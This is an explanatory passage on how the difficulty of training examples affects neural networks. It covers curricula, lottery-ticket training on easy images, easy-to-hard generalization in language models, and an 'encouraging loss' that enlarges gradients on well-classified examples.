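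*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports training an open language model for mathematics and search with a curriculum for the first 0.99 trillion tokens of pretraining. Its developers sorted general text from simple to complex vocabulary but left code and mathematics unsorted, because vocabulary is a poor guide to their difficulty. In a controlled comparison, the curriculum made the model better at predicting code and mathematics and slightly worse at predicting general text. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) tested the order of examples in fine-tuning, using three pretrained models and three training budgets. Going from easy to hard did not give the best accuracy on hard questions in any of the nine combinations. Mixing the same examples at random, or reversing the order, was always at least as good. A pretrained model may already have learned what an easy first stage would teach it.

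Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, found a clearer benefit in the first few hundred steps of training image classifiers. They studied a way to find small networks that perform as well as large ones:

1. Train the large network for a few hundred steps and save its weights.
2. Continue training to the end, then delete the 20% of weights closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their saved values and train again.
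4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until few weights remain.

This fails if the saved weights come from an untrained network, so the first few hundred steps must do something important. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training needed 400 steps, but 200 steps on only the easiest images, as ranked by EL2N scores, produced equally good small networks. Training on the hardest images instead was worse than training on random ones, and on CIFAR-10 it was little better than skipping this phase. When half the images had random labels during this phase, training on all of them was useless, but training on the easy ones still worked because the ranking had put most of the mislabelled images among the hard ones.

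They also found that over the first 200 steps, batches of easy images usually gave larger average gradients than random batches, even though images with low EL2N scores should give small gradients. The researchers suggest that the gradients of easy images point in more similar directions, so they add up instead of cancelling. The images were also not yet easy for the network being trained, because the EL2N scores came from other networks that had trained for about 20 epochs, and an untrained network gets most of these images wrong. So the experiment shows that images a network learns quickly are useful early in training, but it doesn't show that examples the network already predicts well are useful.

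Easy examples did not bring the same benefit during learning-rate warmup, another early phase, in which the learning rate rises gradually to a high value to keep training stable. Warming up on the easiest images led to lower final accuracy than warming up on random or hard ones. The best difficulty early in training therefore depends on the purpose of the phase.

### Learning to solve hard problems from easy ones

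Easy examples may also teach a skill that carries over to harder cases. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured this with four sets of questions, covering school and college science, general knowledge and mathematics. They defined difficulty in human terms, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, and also by a model's loss. They compared three results on hard test questions:

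gap recovered = (score after easy examples − score with no examples) / (score after hard examples − score with no examples)

In the experiments, which used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. For instance, if a model scores 50% without examples, 70% after hard ones and 66% after easy ones, easy examples give 80% of the improvement.

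Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge that a pretrained model already has. One of their methods only put examples in the prompt and did not change any parameters, so part of the effect does not depend on gradients. They also argue that hard questions take longer to label and that their labels contain more mistakes. They cite a finding that even people who have or are studying for doctorates can get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. When easy examples were cheaper to label or had fewer wrong labels, training on them could give better results on hard questions than training on hard ones.

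Earlier work had suggested the opposite. Hase and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which BERT models did worse at commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning on easy examples than on hard ones, and a 2023 study in which prompts with more complex examples worked better. Later work suggests that the gap between training and test difficulty matters. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that models transferred less as the gap grew in either direction. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training only on smaller problems improved results on larger ones with nearly every training method, as long as the problems took the same form. Writing the same procedure in a different form removed almost all the benefit.

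Some evidence from reinforcement learning supports favouring hard examples. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five models, each on a different difficulty level, and tested them all on an equal mix of the levels. The models trained on the two hardest levels did best overall and could still solve easy problems, while those trained on easy problems did not improve on hard ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied training in which a stronger model corrects a weaker model's own attempts. Training on a varied mixture generally gave better results than training only on school mathematics or only on extremely hard problems.

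Another option is to make hard problems easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model could not solve and rewrote them as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. The model could solve some of these, which gave it correct solutions to train on. On the original problems, it reached 11.1% after training on questions with four options, 15.5% with ten options and 18.9% with blanks to fill in.

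### Does cross-entropy undervalue easy examples?

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the shrinking gradient is a flaw. A network uses the same layers for every image, so a picture of a dog it already recognises could still help those layers learn useful features. Cross-entropy makes that contribution tiny. It also does little to move the boundary further from images the network already classifies correctly, and a nearby boundary was the weakness of networks trained only on their mistakes.

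To test this, they added a bonus for confident correct answers:

encouraging loss = −ln p + ln(1 − p)

With three categories, the cross-entropy loss is −a + ln(e^a + e^b + e^c), where a is the correct logit. Adding the bonus removes e^a from the second term, leaving −a + ln(e^b + e^c). The gradient on the correct logit is then −1, however confident the network is.

This loss has no minimum, because the network can keep lowering it by becoming more confident. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested milder versions, in which the bonus stops getting steeper once p passes a threshold. The table shows the size of the gradient on the correct logit.

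| Probability of the correct answer | Cross-entropy | Full bonus | Bonus with threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 |

The mild version still gives easy examples smaller gradients than hard ones, but at p = 0.99 its gradient is five times that of cross-entropy.

Accuracy improved on every task tested, usually by half a percentage point to one point. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 went from 75.5% to 76.4%, averaged over five runs. Larger gradients act partly like a higher learning rate, so the researchers tested whether that explained the gains, using two sets of small images. Doubling the learning rate under cross-entropy lowered accuracy, and halving it under the full bonus raised accuracy. They also retrained only the last layer of two finished networks with ordinary cross-entropy. The network whose earlier layers had trained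 with the bonus reached 93.0%, compared with 91.7% for the other, which supports the argument about shared features.

The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried several thresholds and reported each network's best test accuracy, which gives a method with more settings more chances to do well. The full bonus made a translation model's gradients more than five times as long and lowered its scores. Networks trained with a bonus were also slightly too confident in their answers. Zhao and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by combining the bonus with label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than completely certain.

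The focal loss does the opposite of this bonus, yet it improved object detectors. The two results are compatible because a detector's easy examples are mostly background boxes, whereas those in Zhao and colleagues' image datasets belong to the categories the network has to learn. One of their largest gains was on a dataset of 8,142 species with very uneven numbers of photographs. The bonus raised accuracy on its rarest species from 59.8% to as much as 62.6%, although most of the easy examples probably came from common species.
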